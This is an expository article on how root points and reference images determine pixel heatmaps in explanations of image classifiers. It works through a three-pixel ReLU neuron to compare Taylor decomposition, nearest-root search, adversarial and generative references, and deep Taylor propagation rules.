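# Root points and reference images in heatmap explanations of image classifiers

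## What a root point is and why a heatmap depends on it

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns a score $f(x)$ for each class it can assign, such as "building" or "cat". Most current classifiers are large neural networks, and a high score for "cat" does not show which parts of the image produced it. A heatmap is meant to show this by giving each pixel $p$ a number $R_p$, called its relevance, which is the pixel's share of the score. Researchers use heatmaps to check, for instance, whether a bird classifier depends on the bird or on the water behind it.

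Many heatmap methods compare the picture with a reference image (or reference input, often called the baseline) that contains no evidence of the class, such as the same scene with the object blurred or a plain black image. If the classifier's score for the class is exactly zero at the reference image, that image is a root point. The name comes from mathematics, where a root of a function is an input at which the function equals zero. Two reference images can give very different heatmaps for the same picture and classifier, and a single artificial neuron with three input pixels can illustrate why.

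### One neuron, three pixels

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In many image classifiers that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones by zero. Take the neuron

$$s(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 - 1, \qquad f(x) = \max(0, s(x)),$$

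with pixel values from 0 (black) to 2 (white), and the input (2, 1, 1). The sum is 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the score is 2. Brightness in pixels 1 and 2 raises the score and brightness in pixel 3 lowers it.

The gradient of the score contains one slope per pixel, which is how fast the score changes when that pixel alone changes a little. The gradient is (1, 2, −1) wherever $s$ is positive and (0, 0, 0) wherever $s$ is negative, because the output is constant there. A linear region is a connected set of inputs that share one gradient. This neuron has two, one on each side of the plane $s = 0$.

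One could display the gradient itself as a heatmap. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a common version, sensitivity analysis, which squares the slopes. For the neuron, this gives (1, 4, 1). These numbers add up to 6, not to the score of 2, and they are the same whether an input activates the neuron barely or strongly. In the tutorial's example of a car detector, the squared slopes show which pixels would make an image more or less of a car if changed, but explaining what makes it a car in the first place requires a point of comparison.

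### Contribution relative to what?

"Pixel 1 contributed 2 to the score" means that the score would have been 2 lower if pixel 1 had had a different value, and someone has to specify that value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this need to the way people ordinarily assign blame, which is by implicitly comparing the outcome with a case in which the cause was absent. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, every method whose relevances add up to a total needs such a reference, though some leave it implicit in their formulas.

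The comparison is easiest to see for a linear score, $f(x) = \sum_p w_p x_p + b$. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, take any root point $\tilde{x}$ and rewrite the score around it. Since $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, subtracting it changes nothing, the bias $b$ cancels, and what remains is

$$f(x) = \sum_p w_p\,(x_p - \tilde{x}_p).$$

Each pixel now has its own term, the slope times the distance from the reference. This decomposition is exact, but we can choose which root to use as the reference, because a linear score of several pixels has infinitely many roots.

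For a curved function the same step works approximately. The first-order Taylor expansion describes a function near a chosen point by its value there plus slope times distance:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p) + \varepsilon.$$

The last term, $\varepsilon$, collects whatever the straight-line approximation misses. At a root point the first term vanishes, and the summands can serve as relevances:

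$$R_p = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p).$$

This is the Taylor decomposition, which uses the slopes at the root point, not at the picture being explained. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, but a similar decomposition already existed in econometrics.

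The score left in $\varepsilon$ also depends on the root. Sarpong and Commey's running example is the product $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the score is 1. At the root (1, 0), the gradient is (0, 1) and the input minus the root is (0, 1), so the Taylor heatmap assigns the whole score to the second feature. At the root (0, 0), the gradient is zero, so the heatmap is zero for both features and the whole score is left in $\varepsilon$.

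### Several roots for one input

For the three-pixel neuron, setting pixel 1 to black gives (0, 1, 1), where $s$ = 0 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so this is a root point. Setting pixel 2 to black gives (2, 0, 1), which is also a root point. Dimming all three pixels to a third of their brightness gives a third root point, which lies on the straight line from the picture to full black.

| Reference input | Input minus reference | Gradient used | Heatmap | Sum |
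|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1), pixel 1 black | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 2, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (2, 0, 1), pixel 2 black | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), all dimmed | (4/3, 2/3, 2/3) | (1, 2, −1) | (4/3, 4/3, −2/3) | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0), all black | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The first two rows are both correct as comparisons with a reference, though they would contradict each other as statements about the neuron alone. The neuron's score reaches 2 only when pixels 1 and 2 are both present, and it drops to zero if either is removed, so whichever pixel the reference removes gets all the credit.

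The gradient column depends on a convention. A root of the form $s = 0$ sits at the hinge of the ReLU, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1 and has no single value. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, point out that any value from 0 to 1 is mathematically defensible there, and that the widely used libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX use 0. With that setting, the first three heatmaps would be empty. The column instead uses the gradient from the active side, where $s$ is slightly positive, because the picture being explained lies on that side.

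In the last row, the all-black input gives $s$ = −1, well below the hinge, so the score is zero and the gradient is also zero under any convention. The Taylor decomposition therefore accounts for none of the score of 2. For this formula, a useful root point must have a zero score and also border the linear region that contains the picture.

### The blurred building

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the idea with a cartoon. A hypothetical function $f$ detects buildings, and the input shows a building surrounded by trees and sky. The root point is the same image with only the building blurred.

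The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ is then an image of the building only. Trees and sky have the same values in both pictures, so their difference and their relevance are zero, no matter how steep the gradient is there. The other factor is the gradient at the blurred image, which measures how strongly, and in which direction, the building score would change with each pixel. Relevance is the product of the two factors, so its sign depends on both. For example, a pixel in a window frame may be darker than in the blurred image, which makes the difference negative. If the score also rises as that pixel darkens, the gradient is negative too and the relevance is positive. For a colour picture, this gives one heatmap per colour channel, and Montavon and colleagues add the three together.

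They use the cartoon to describe a good root: it removes the object and otherwise changes the picture as little as possible. Searching for such points and producing them by blurring are separate technical problems. But the cartoon also assumes that the building score depends only on the building, which real classifiers can violate. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, examined a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs where the background nearly always matched the bird. The background accounted on average for 46 percent of its prediction score, and accuracy fell from 98 to 41 percent on pictures with mismatched backgrounds. For a classifier like that, an image with only the bird blurred may keep a high score and so not be a root. If it were used as the reference anyway, the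 water would get no relevance, because the choice of reference had already excluded it.

### Properties that do not fix the answer

Montavon and colleagues state two reasonable requirements for heatmaps of scores that are never negative, but these do not single out one correct heatmap. A heatmap is conservative if its relevances add up to the score, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$, for every image, and positive if no relevance is below zero. A heatmap with both properties is consistent. An image with zero score then gets an empty heatmap, since non-negative numbers add up to zero only if they are all zero.

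They then give two rules that satisfy both requirements but are plainly useless. The first spreads the score evenly over all pixels. For the neuron, this gives (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), so pixel 3 gets a positive share even though its brightness counts against the class. The second puts the whole score on the first pixel of every image, which gives (2, 0, 0). Blacking out pixel 1 produces the same heatmap, so a reader can't tell from the values alone whether they came from a sensible comparison.

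Requiring positivity is also debatable, because it assumes that no pixel is evidence against the detected object. Bach and colleagues instead want negative relevance to mark evidence against the class. They illustrate this with two conservative rules for a linear classifier. The first divides the score in proportion to the size of each term regardless of sign, which gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.4) for the neuron with terms 2, 2 and −1. The second keeps the signs and shares the bias equally, which gives (5/3, 5/3, −4/3). Both add up to 2, but Bach and colleagues consider the second more plausible for many classification problems. The dimmed root in the table also gives pixel 3 negative relevance, while the two blacked-out roots assign it no relevance because they leave it unchanged.

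In practice, the choice of algorithm has to determine what the requirements leave open, which in a Taylor decomposition mostly means choosing the root. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) still lists the choice of root and the handling of the bias as the two core design choices for methods that grew out of the 2015 work.

### What a score of zero means

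This assumes that a score of zero means "no evidence", which depends on how the score is defined. Bach and colleagues assume a classifier whose score is positive when it detects the object and negative when it does not. A root is then a point on the decision boundary, where the classifier is maximally uncertain. If the classifier outputs a probability, they first subtract 0.5 so that zero still falls on the decision boundary. Without the subtraction, zero would mean certainty that the object is absent, and an image with that score looks quite different from one on which the classifier is undecided.

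Montavon and colleagues start from a score that cannot go below zero, such as the output of a ReLU, where zero means the object is absent. The two readings of zero differ for the neuron, because the ReLU's input $s$ is zero only on a plane, whereas its output $f$ is zero on that plane and everywhere on one side of it. The black image is a root of $f$ but not of $s$.

Roots are harder to interpret in classifiers with many classes. These classifiers usually compute one unbounded number per class, the logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the zero of a single logit has no fixed meaning. Suppose $s$ is the logit of class A and the logit of a rival class B is always 0. At (2, 1, 1) the probability of A is about 0.88. Adding $x_3$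 to both logits changes them to 3 and 1 at this point but leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input. However, the logit of A is now $x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$. Blacking out pixel 1 gives a logit of 1, so (0, 1, 1) is no longer a root, and the explanation no longer includes pixel 3 because the logit doesn't depend on it.

The effect is large in real networks. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two final layers for one network that differ only by such a shift and therefore make identical predictions. Using grids of pictures from different classes, they measured how much of the heatmaps' positive relevance fell on the picture of the right class. The share was 65.7 percent for one version and 11.9 percent for the other. Setpal and Liu prove a related result for a type of heatmap that sums to the logit. Adding the same pattern to the heatmaps of all classes does not change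 the probabilities they imply, whatever the pattern is.

They propose explaining differences between logits, because a shift common to all logits cancels out. The difference between two logits is zero exactly where the two classes are equally probable, so a root point can again be read as a point on the decision boundary. This change can reverse the sign of an image region's contribution. In an example in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a locomotive contributes positively to the raw score for "passenger car", but negatively when the explained quantity compares that class with its competitors. A classifier with a single yes-or-no output does not have the problem, because its logit is zero at a probability of one half. Gairola and colleagues therefore trained the final layer with a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, and found that the heatmaps located the object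 consistently better.

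## Searching image space for a nearby input with zero score

A photograph has more than a hundred thousand pixel values, and nobody can solve a deep network's equations for zero by hand, so researchers have to search for a root. The search methods they have proposed reach different roots and give different heatmaps, even for the three-pixel neuron.

### Bisecting the line between two images

Bach and colleagues start from other pictures. Their procedure needs a continuous score that changes sign at the decision boundary:

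1. Collect candidate images $x'$, for example unlabelled test pictures, whose score has the opposite sign, so that $f(x)f(x') < 0$.
2. Draw the straight line $a x + (1-a) x'$ between the picture and a candidate. The score changes sign along it, so it must be zero somewhere.
3. Compute the score at the midpoint, keep the half whose ends still have opposite signs, and repeat until the remaining piece is short enough.
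4. Each candidate gives one root. Keep the root with the smallest Taylor error $\varepsilon$, or average over several roots with small errors.

For the neuron, the sign test must use the sum $s$, because the output $f$ is never negative. The black image has $s = -1$ and the picture (2, 1, 1) has $s = 2$, so a point a fraction $a$ of the way from black to the picture has $s = 3a - 1$. The midpoint has $s = 0.5$, so the zero is in the darker half. Then $a = 0.25$ gives −0.25, $a = 0.375$ gives 0.125, and further halving converges to $a = 1/3$. The root is (0.67, 0.33, 0.33), the dimmed picture from the earlier table, with the heatmap (1.33, 1.33, −0.67). Ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length, and each needs one evaluation of the score.

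The heatmap depends on the candidate from which the search starts, though. Starting instead from (0, 0, 2), where pixels 1 and 2 are black, pixel 3 is white and $s = -3$, gives the root (1.2, 0.6, 1.4) and the heatmap (0.8, 0.8, 0.4). Pixel 3, which counted against the class before, now counts for it. Both roots border the same linear region, so the Taylor error $\varepsilon$ is zero for both and can't be used to choose between them. Averaging the two heatmaps gives (1.07, 1.07, −0.13), in which the contradictory values for pixel 3 nearly cancel.

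Photographs pose a further difficulty because a point on the line is a blend of two pictures, like a double exposure, and the classifier has probably never been trained on anything similar. Bach and colleagues consider using the closest image of a different class as the candidate, but they warn that natural images are so sparse that the line will probably still pass through unrealistic images and produce a poor heatmap. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, add that even the closest training image of another class is usually far from the picture being explained.

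### The nearest root

Montavon and colleagues turn their description of a good root, one that removes the object and changes little else, into an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\xi}\ \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\xi) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \xi \in \mathcal{X}.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of allowed images, such as those whose pixel values all lie between black and white. The solution is the nearest root $\tilde{x}$.

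For a smooth score, this choice makes the heatmap positive. Suppose first that no pixel reaches the end of its range. At the nearest root, a small move along the surface $f = 0$ cannot shorten the distance to $x$, so the line from $\tilde{x}$ to $x$ must be perpendicular to that surface. The gradient is also perpendicular to it. The two are therefore parallel,

$$x - \tilde{x} = t\,\nabla f(\tilde{x}),$$

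for some number $t$. This number is positive, because the score has to rise on the way from the root to the picture. If it fell below zero first, it would cross zero again before reaching $f(x) > 0$, and that crossing would be a nearer root. Putting the difference into the Taylor formula gives

$$R_p = t\left(\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}}\right)^2,$$

which can't be negative. But this means that positivity is a consequence of the search. It is no evidence that the classifier found nothing speaking against the class.

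The neuron's squared slopes are 1, 4 and 1, which sum to 6, and $s$ has to fall by 2, so $t = 2/6 = 1/3$. The nearest root is (1.67, 0.33, 1.33), which is 0.82 from the picture, half the distance of the dimmed root. The heatmap is (0.33, 1.33, 0.33). The search darkens pixels 1 and 2 but brightens pixel 3, so pixel 3 gets positive relevance for being darker in the picture than in the reference.

Limiting pixels to their valid range can change the nearest root and therefore the heatmap. The input (2, 0.5, 0) also has a score of 2, but its unrestricted nearest root would need a value of −0.17 in pixel 2, which is darker than black. Within the valid range, pixel 2 stops at 0 and the other two pixels have to change more, so the nearest root is (1.5, 0, 0.5). The heatmap changes from (0.33, 1.33, 0.33) to (0.5, 1, 0.5). The difference between the input and the root is no longer parallel to the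 gradient, but every pixel still moves in the direction that lowers the score, so the relevances stay non-negative.

The derivation also needs a nonzero gradient at the root. A smooth score that never goes below zero has its minimum at every root, so its gradient is zero there and the heatmap is empty. One remedy is to stop the search while the score is still slightly above zero.

### Sensitivity analysis as a very short search

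Sensitivity analysis, which squares the slopes at the picture itself, fits into the same scheme. Montavon and colleagues derive it as a Taylor decomposition whose reference lies an infinitesimal step downhill, at $\xi = x - \delta\,\nabla f(x)$ with a tiny $\delta$. The gradient hardly changes over such a short step, so

$$f(x) = f(\xi) + \sum_p \delta \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right)^2.$$

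With $\delta = 0.01$, the neuron's reference is (1.99, 0.98, 1.01) and the relevances are (0.01, 0.04, 0.01). The relevances account for 0.06 of the score. The other 1.94 remains in $f(\xi)$, which the heatmap does not distribute, so only the ratios between pixel relevances are meaningful.

A longer step, $\delta = 1/3$, reaches the nearest root, so for a single neuron the two methods agree up to scale. They can disagree when the gradient changes between the picture and the root. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a curved decision boundary in two dimensions. The gradient at the picture may point to a local optimum where the score is still positive, or to a distant part of the boundary, while the nearest point of the other class lies in a very different direction.

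### The two-digit experiment

Montavon and colleagues tested the nearest root on a network small enough for the search to work. Each input was a 28 by 56 pixel image of two handwritten MNIST digits side by side. The network had to output 100 if one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Digits from 4 to 9 served as distractors. The network had a single layer of 400 hidden neurons, each a ReLU like the running example, and added up their outputs. They trained it for 300,000 steps on 20 images at a time. They kept all biases at or below zero, which guarantees that a root exists, because an all-zero input then activates no neurons and the output is zero.

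The root was the nearest point at which the score was below a tenth of its original value. The resulting heatmaps put most of the relevance on the digit to be detected and were mostly positive, as expected from the derivation. They were selective but missed parts of the digit. Sensitivity analysis also found the right digit, but its response was strong at some points and weak at others, and it gave considerable relevance to the empty border of the image.

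However, when Montavon and colleagues plotted the sum of each nearest-root heatmap against the network's output, a large fraction of the relevance was missing. Up to a tenth of the score is missing because the search deliberately stops early. The rest is missing because a sum of ReLUs is convex, meaning that it only bends upwards, so a straight-line approximation drawn at the root runs on or below it. A hidden neuron that is active at the picture but inactive at the root has no slope at the root, so its whole contribution ends up in $\varepsilon$.

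Convexity also makes this search unusually easy. The images that score below a given value form a convex set, so exactly one of them is nearest to the picture, and a standard optimiser can find it. Deeper networks generally lack this property, so this experiment is a favourable case for the nearest root, but conservation still fails.

### What goes wrong in deep networks

In a deep network, the nearest root may look exactly like the input image. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier assigns it another class. Bach and colleagues warned that a local search can end at such a point, which would make the heatmap uninformative.

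In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) searched for the nearest change of class around photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, using the standard network ResNet-50. The average distance was about 0.55. At this network's usual input size, with pixel values from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to changing every colour value by about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps. This change is too small to see, whereas in the blurred-building cartoon the difference between picture and root was an image of the building. That example relied on the assumption that the smallest change that removes the score also removes the object, which is false for ordinary deep networks.

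A search may also fail to find the nearest root. The problem is not convex in general, so an iterative search can get stuck, and Montavon and colleagues note that the problem may not be solvable at all. For ReLU networks, finding the exact nearest boundary is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Wang and colleagues therefore ran several adversarial attacks, which are procedures for finding adversarial examples, and kept the closest result. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, one type of attack found boundary points at an average distance of 0.41. Adding a second attack reduced the average to 0.12, less than a third of that distance.

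Even a correctly located root may have an unhelpful gradient. A deep ReLU network can have very many linear regions around one picture. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) describes how gradients fluctuate more sharply from point to point as networks get deeper, until they resemble white noise. A Taylor heatmap uses the gradient at a single point, so it contains this noise too.

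The usual response is to average. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* recommends SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the picture. Goh and colleagues apply the same idea to the Taylor decomposition in a method called SmoothTaylor. It adds random noise to the picture $x$ to get 100 to 200 expansion points $z$, multiplies the gradient at each point by $x - z$, and averages the products. The points have to be close enough to $x$ for the approximation to hold but far enough apart to fall into many linear regions. Goh and colleagues argue that roots taken from the training data may be too far away.

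Goh and colleagues report that SmoothTaylor produces less noisy heatmaps and identifies influential pixels better than integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference image. They call the expansion points roots, but choose them to have about the same score as the picture instead of a score of zero, which leaves almost no score difference to distribute. On the neuron, the average attribution tends to (0, 0, 0) as long as all the noisy points stay on the active side of the hinge, because positive and negative deviations cancel. Only points that cross into another linear region contribute. The result therefore reflects how the gradient varies around the picture more than how the score of 2 came about.

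The last obstacle is the amount of computation. Sensitivity analysis needs one gradient, but the first of Wang and colleagues' attacks alone could use 700 for each ImageNet picture, because they allowed up to 100 steps at each of seven distance limits. Montavon and colleagues avoided the search by using a formula to choose a root for each neuron.

### Stepping to another class

Some researchers have deliberately used adversarial examples as reference images. They argue that a classifier separates classes, so an explanation should describe the nearby boundary between the picture's class and another. A blurred or black image may be far from that boundary.

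Wang and colleagues propose two heatmaps of this kind. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient of the predicted class's score at the closest boundary point. Boundary-based integrated gradients adds up gradients along the straight line from that point to the image, so it includes the other linear regions the line crosses. The boundary point is a root of the difference between the logits of the predicted class and a rival class. The gradient of that difference is perpendicular to the boundary, but both methods use the gradient of the predicted class alone.

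They tested the methods on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn boxes around the object, and measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box. On the standard ResNet-50, the gradient at the boundary point scored 0.47, the same as the gradient at the picture, so finding the boundary gained nothing by this measure. Adding up gradients along the line raised the score to 0.54. Integrated gradients from an all-zero image reached 0.50, and SmoothGrad, which needs no reference image, reached 0.55.

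The boundary reference has a clearer advantage on another measure. Positive relevance made up 87 percent of the total absolute relevance inside the box for boundary-based integrated gradients, and 51 percent for the version starting from zero. Calling this an improvement assumes that everything in the box should support the class, but Wang and colleagues concede that many boxes are too large or miss part of the relevant objects.

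The search weakens the comparison further because it changed the predicted class for only 72 percent of the pictures on the standard ResNet-50. For the others, it returned the last point the first attack reached, which was not known to lie on or beyond any boundary.

The results were better on robust networks, which researchers train on adversarial examples so that tiny changes don't alter the prediction. On one of these, boundary-based integrated gradients placed 74 percent of its positive relevance in the box, compared with 65 percent when starting from the all-zero image. The nearest boundary was also further away, at about 2.6, yet the gradient there differed much less from the gradient at the picture, by 0.41 instead of 8.48. These are absolute differences, so smaller gradients overall could explain part of the drop. Still, the results fit Wang and colleagues' main argument that a smoother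 network makes the local gradient a better guide to the boundary.

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, let the search determine both the reference and the path to it. They first consider simply lowering the score of the true class until all classes are equally probable. This usually fails, because nothing controls which other class rises in the meantime, and often a single one takes over. They therefore choose the rival in advance:

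1. Pick a false class $i$ and compute the gradient of its output at the current image.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed amount, 0.05 in their experiments, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
3. For each pixel, multiply this move by the slope of the true class's output, and subtract the product from the pixel's running total.
4. Repeat until the classifier predicts class $i$ or the number of steps reaches a set maximum.
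5. Do the same for other false classes and add up the heatmaps.

ImageNet has 999 false classes for every picture, so Pan and colleagues sample 20. They argue that this is enough because many comparisons share the same information. For example, what distinguishes a Labrador from a cat also largely distinguishes a shepherd dog from a cat.

To run this on the neuron, let $s$ be the logit of the true class and fix the other class's logit at 0. Each step lowers pixels 1 and 2 by 0.05 and raises pixel 3 by 0.05, which reduces $s$ by 0.2. After ten steps the search reaches (1.5, 0.5, 1.5), where the classes tie, and the accumulated heatmap is (0.5, 1, 0.5). This heatmap gives pixel 2 twice as much relevance as pixel 1, compared with four times as much for the nearest root. The signed steps find the root that minimises the largest change to any one pixel, whereas the nearest root minimises the sum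 of the squared changes.

| Search on the neuron | Root reached | Distance from picture | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection from (0, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.63 | (1.33, 1.33, −0.67) |
| Bisection from (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 0.6, 1.4) | 0.98 | (0.8, 0.8, 0.4) |
| Nearest root | (1.67, 0.33, 1.33) | 0.82 | (0.33, 1.33, 0.33) |
| Equal steps in every pixel | (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.87 | (0.5, 1, 0.5) |

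All four heatmaps add up to 2 and use the gradient (1, 2, −1). They differ only because the searches ended in different places.

Searching for a nearby input removes the need to choose between a black and a blurred reference image, but the end point of the search still serves as the reference, and it depends on the step size, the step rule, the sampled classes and the stopping rule. Pan and colleagues are therefore only partly right that their method needs no reference image, and *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) is only partly right that adversarial examples remove the ambiguity of choosing one.

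### Keeping the search among realistic images

Another way to avoid imperceptible changes is to let the search visit only images that look real. A generative model, which is a network trained to produce new images similar to its training data, can enforce this. Shih and colleagues look for the closest realistic image that the classifier assigns to a chosen class $c$:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\ \|x - \tilde{x}\| - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_{c}(\tilde{x}).$$

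$R$ is the probability that the image is realistic, and $S_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. A trained generator takes a picture and a target class and outputs the reference image directly, so the optimization doesn't have to be repeated for every picture. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator's training objective also includes the classifier's output, the distance from the original picture, and a term that requires a translation to another class and back to restore the original.

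To explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, the ideal reference keeps the C-shaped stroke that the two digits share, erases the top right corner and closes the lower loop. Shih and colleagues report that their generator did this, while the closest training image of a 6 differed from the original in many irrelevant ways. The objective keeps falling as the probability of the target class rises, so the generated image tends to lie beyond the decision boundary. It is useful for comparing two classes, but it is normally not a root.

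The heatmap may then reflect the generator more than the classifier. To check this, Shih and colleagues trained a version without using the classifier. Its reference images failed a randomisation test, which scrambles the classifier's weights and checks whether the heatmaps change.

*medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to medical scans. Its generator builds an image from two lists of numbers, $z_1$ for the anatomy and $z_2$ for the signs of disease as the classifier recognises them. During training, $z_2$ is always zero for healthy images. To explain a scan, medXGAN searches for the $z_1$ and $z_2$ that best reproduce both its pixels and the classifier's output. Setting $z_2$ to zero then gives a healthy version of the same patient's scan. The explanation method, latent integrated gradients, adds up the classifier's gradients as $z_2$ goes from zero back to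 the value found for the scan, so every intermediate image comes from the generator. The reference is an image on which the classifier is confident that the disease is absent, not one at the decision boundary.

On brain scans with tumours, the method gave non-zero relevance to about a fifth as many pixels as integrated gradients with a black reference image. Dravid and colleagues take this as better localisation. But a sparse heatmap can still be wrong, and any pixel that the generator leaves unchanged automatically gets zero relevance. The search was repeatable, reaching nearly the same images from different random starting points. However, the heatmap explains the generator's copy of the scan, and for unusual scans, such as heavily zoomed ones, the copy lost many details. The copies may also be easier to classify than real scans, since the tumour classifier was right on 99 percent of generated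 images and 85 percent of real ones.

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, find references without using the classifier's gradients. They use a diffusion autoencoder, a generative model that compresses an image into a short code for its content plus a noise pattern for fine details. Starting from one source image, they perturb the code at random, generate the corresponding images and record the classifier's scores. They train a small network to predict these scores from the code, and its gradient gives a direction that lowers them. To find a reference for any other image, they move its code along this direction in evenly spaced steps. For the heatmap, they stop where the predicted probability is about zero. This is a line search like that of Bach and colleagues, but through the autoencoder's codes instead of pixel values.

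One direction, found from a single photograph, changed the classifier's decision between young and old for 96 percent of faces. For five findings on chest X-rays, the share ranged from 75 to 91 percent. The generated references also contained changes that were only slightly related to the class. In one example, removing a smile also altered the hair clip, eyes and nose.

Sobieski and Biecek use a heatmap to separate the changes that mattered from those that didn't. For each step along the path, they divide the change in score by the change in each pixel and treat the result as that pixel's slope. But all the pixels change at once, so this formula attributes the whole change in score to each of them. On the neuron, moving in equal steps from the dimmed root to the picture would give every pixel a relevance of 2, including pixel 3, for a total of 6. In a generated sequence, pixels change at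 uneven rates, so the heatmap varies, but the differences reflect when each pixel changed relative to the score, and the heatmap can be unreliable even if the reference image is realistic.

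## Choosing a root point for each neuron: deep Taylor decomposition

All the searches so far treat the classifier as one function and look for one reference input. Montavon and colleagues' method, deep Taylor decomposition, instead finds a root point for each neuron. A ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative, so finding its root takes one line of algebra. The method uses each root to divide the neuron's relevance among its inputs, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The whole procedure takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

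### Passing relevance down the layers

The backward pass comes from Bach and colleagues, who call it layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score. Let $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ be the part of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$ in the layer below. Two equations govern the pass:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

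The left equation means that the shares of a neuron's relevance add up to the whole, and the right one that a neuron collects relevance from every neuron it feeds. Together they keep the total relevance the same in every layer, so the pixel relevances add up to the score. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which is conserved at each junction and therefore in the whole circuit.

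Neither equation determines how to divide $R_j$. Bach and colleagues chose their division rules mostly by heuristics, and deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to derive such rules from root points.

Montavon and colleagues argue that the many small problems are also easier than the large one. In a cat detector, the step at the top layer only has to determine which high-level neurons support "cat", not which pixels do. By the time relevance reaches the lower layers, most of it belongs to neurons that respond to the part of the picture containing the cat, so neurons that respond to the background have little to pass on.

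### One formula, several directions

Take a neuron whose sum $s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ is positive at the input $x$. Choose a direction $v$ and move from $x$ in a straight line against it until the sum reaches zero. Subtracting $t\,v$ from the input lowers the sum by $t\,(w \cdot v)$, where $w \cdot v = \sum_i w_i v_i$, so the required step is $t = s/(w \cdot v)$ and the root is

$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{s}{w \cdot v}\, v.$$

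On the active side of the hinge the gradient is $w$. Multiplying it by the difference between input and root gives each input's share of the neuron's output:

$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = \frac{v_i w_i}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'}}\; s.$$

In a deeper network, the neuron's relevance $R_j$ takes the place of $s$. Conservation holds for every direction with $w \cdot v \neq 0$, because the fractions add up to one:

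$$\sum_i R_i = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'}}\, R_j = R_j.$$

The relevances are also non-negative if no $v_i$ has the opposite sign to its weight. The only remaining choice is the direction, and each propagation rule corresponds to one way of choosing it.

The simplest choice is $v = w$, which leads to the nearest root. This is called the w²-rule because each input's share of the relevance is proportional to its squared weight. It suits inputs that can take any real value. For the running neuron, it gives the nearest-root heatmap from the previous section, (0.33, 1.33, 0.33). The input values affect the total relevance but not how the rule divides it.

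Inside a network, most neurons receive the outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative, and the nearest root may need a negative value. Finding the nearest admissible root would mean solving an optimisation problem for every neuron. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, settle for a direction that may not be the shortest but always reaches an admissible root. In the z⁺-rule, $v_i = x_i$ where the weight is positive and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere. Inputs that support the neuron shrink towards zero in proportion, while inputs that inhibit it stay as they are. At the end of this path only negative terms remain, provided the bias is not positive, so the sum must have crossed zero on the way. The rule is

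$$R_i = \frac{x_i w_i^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'}^+}\, R_j,$$

where $w_i^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise.

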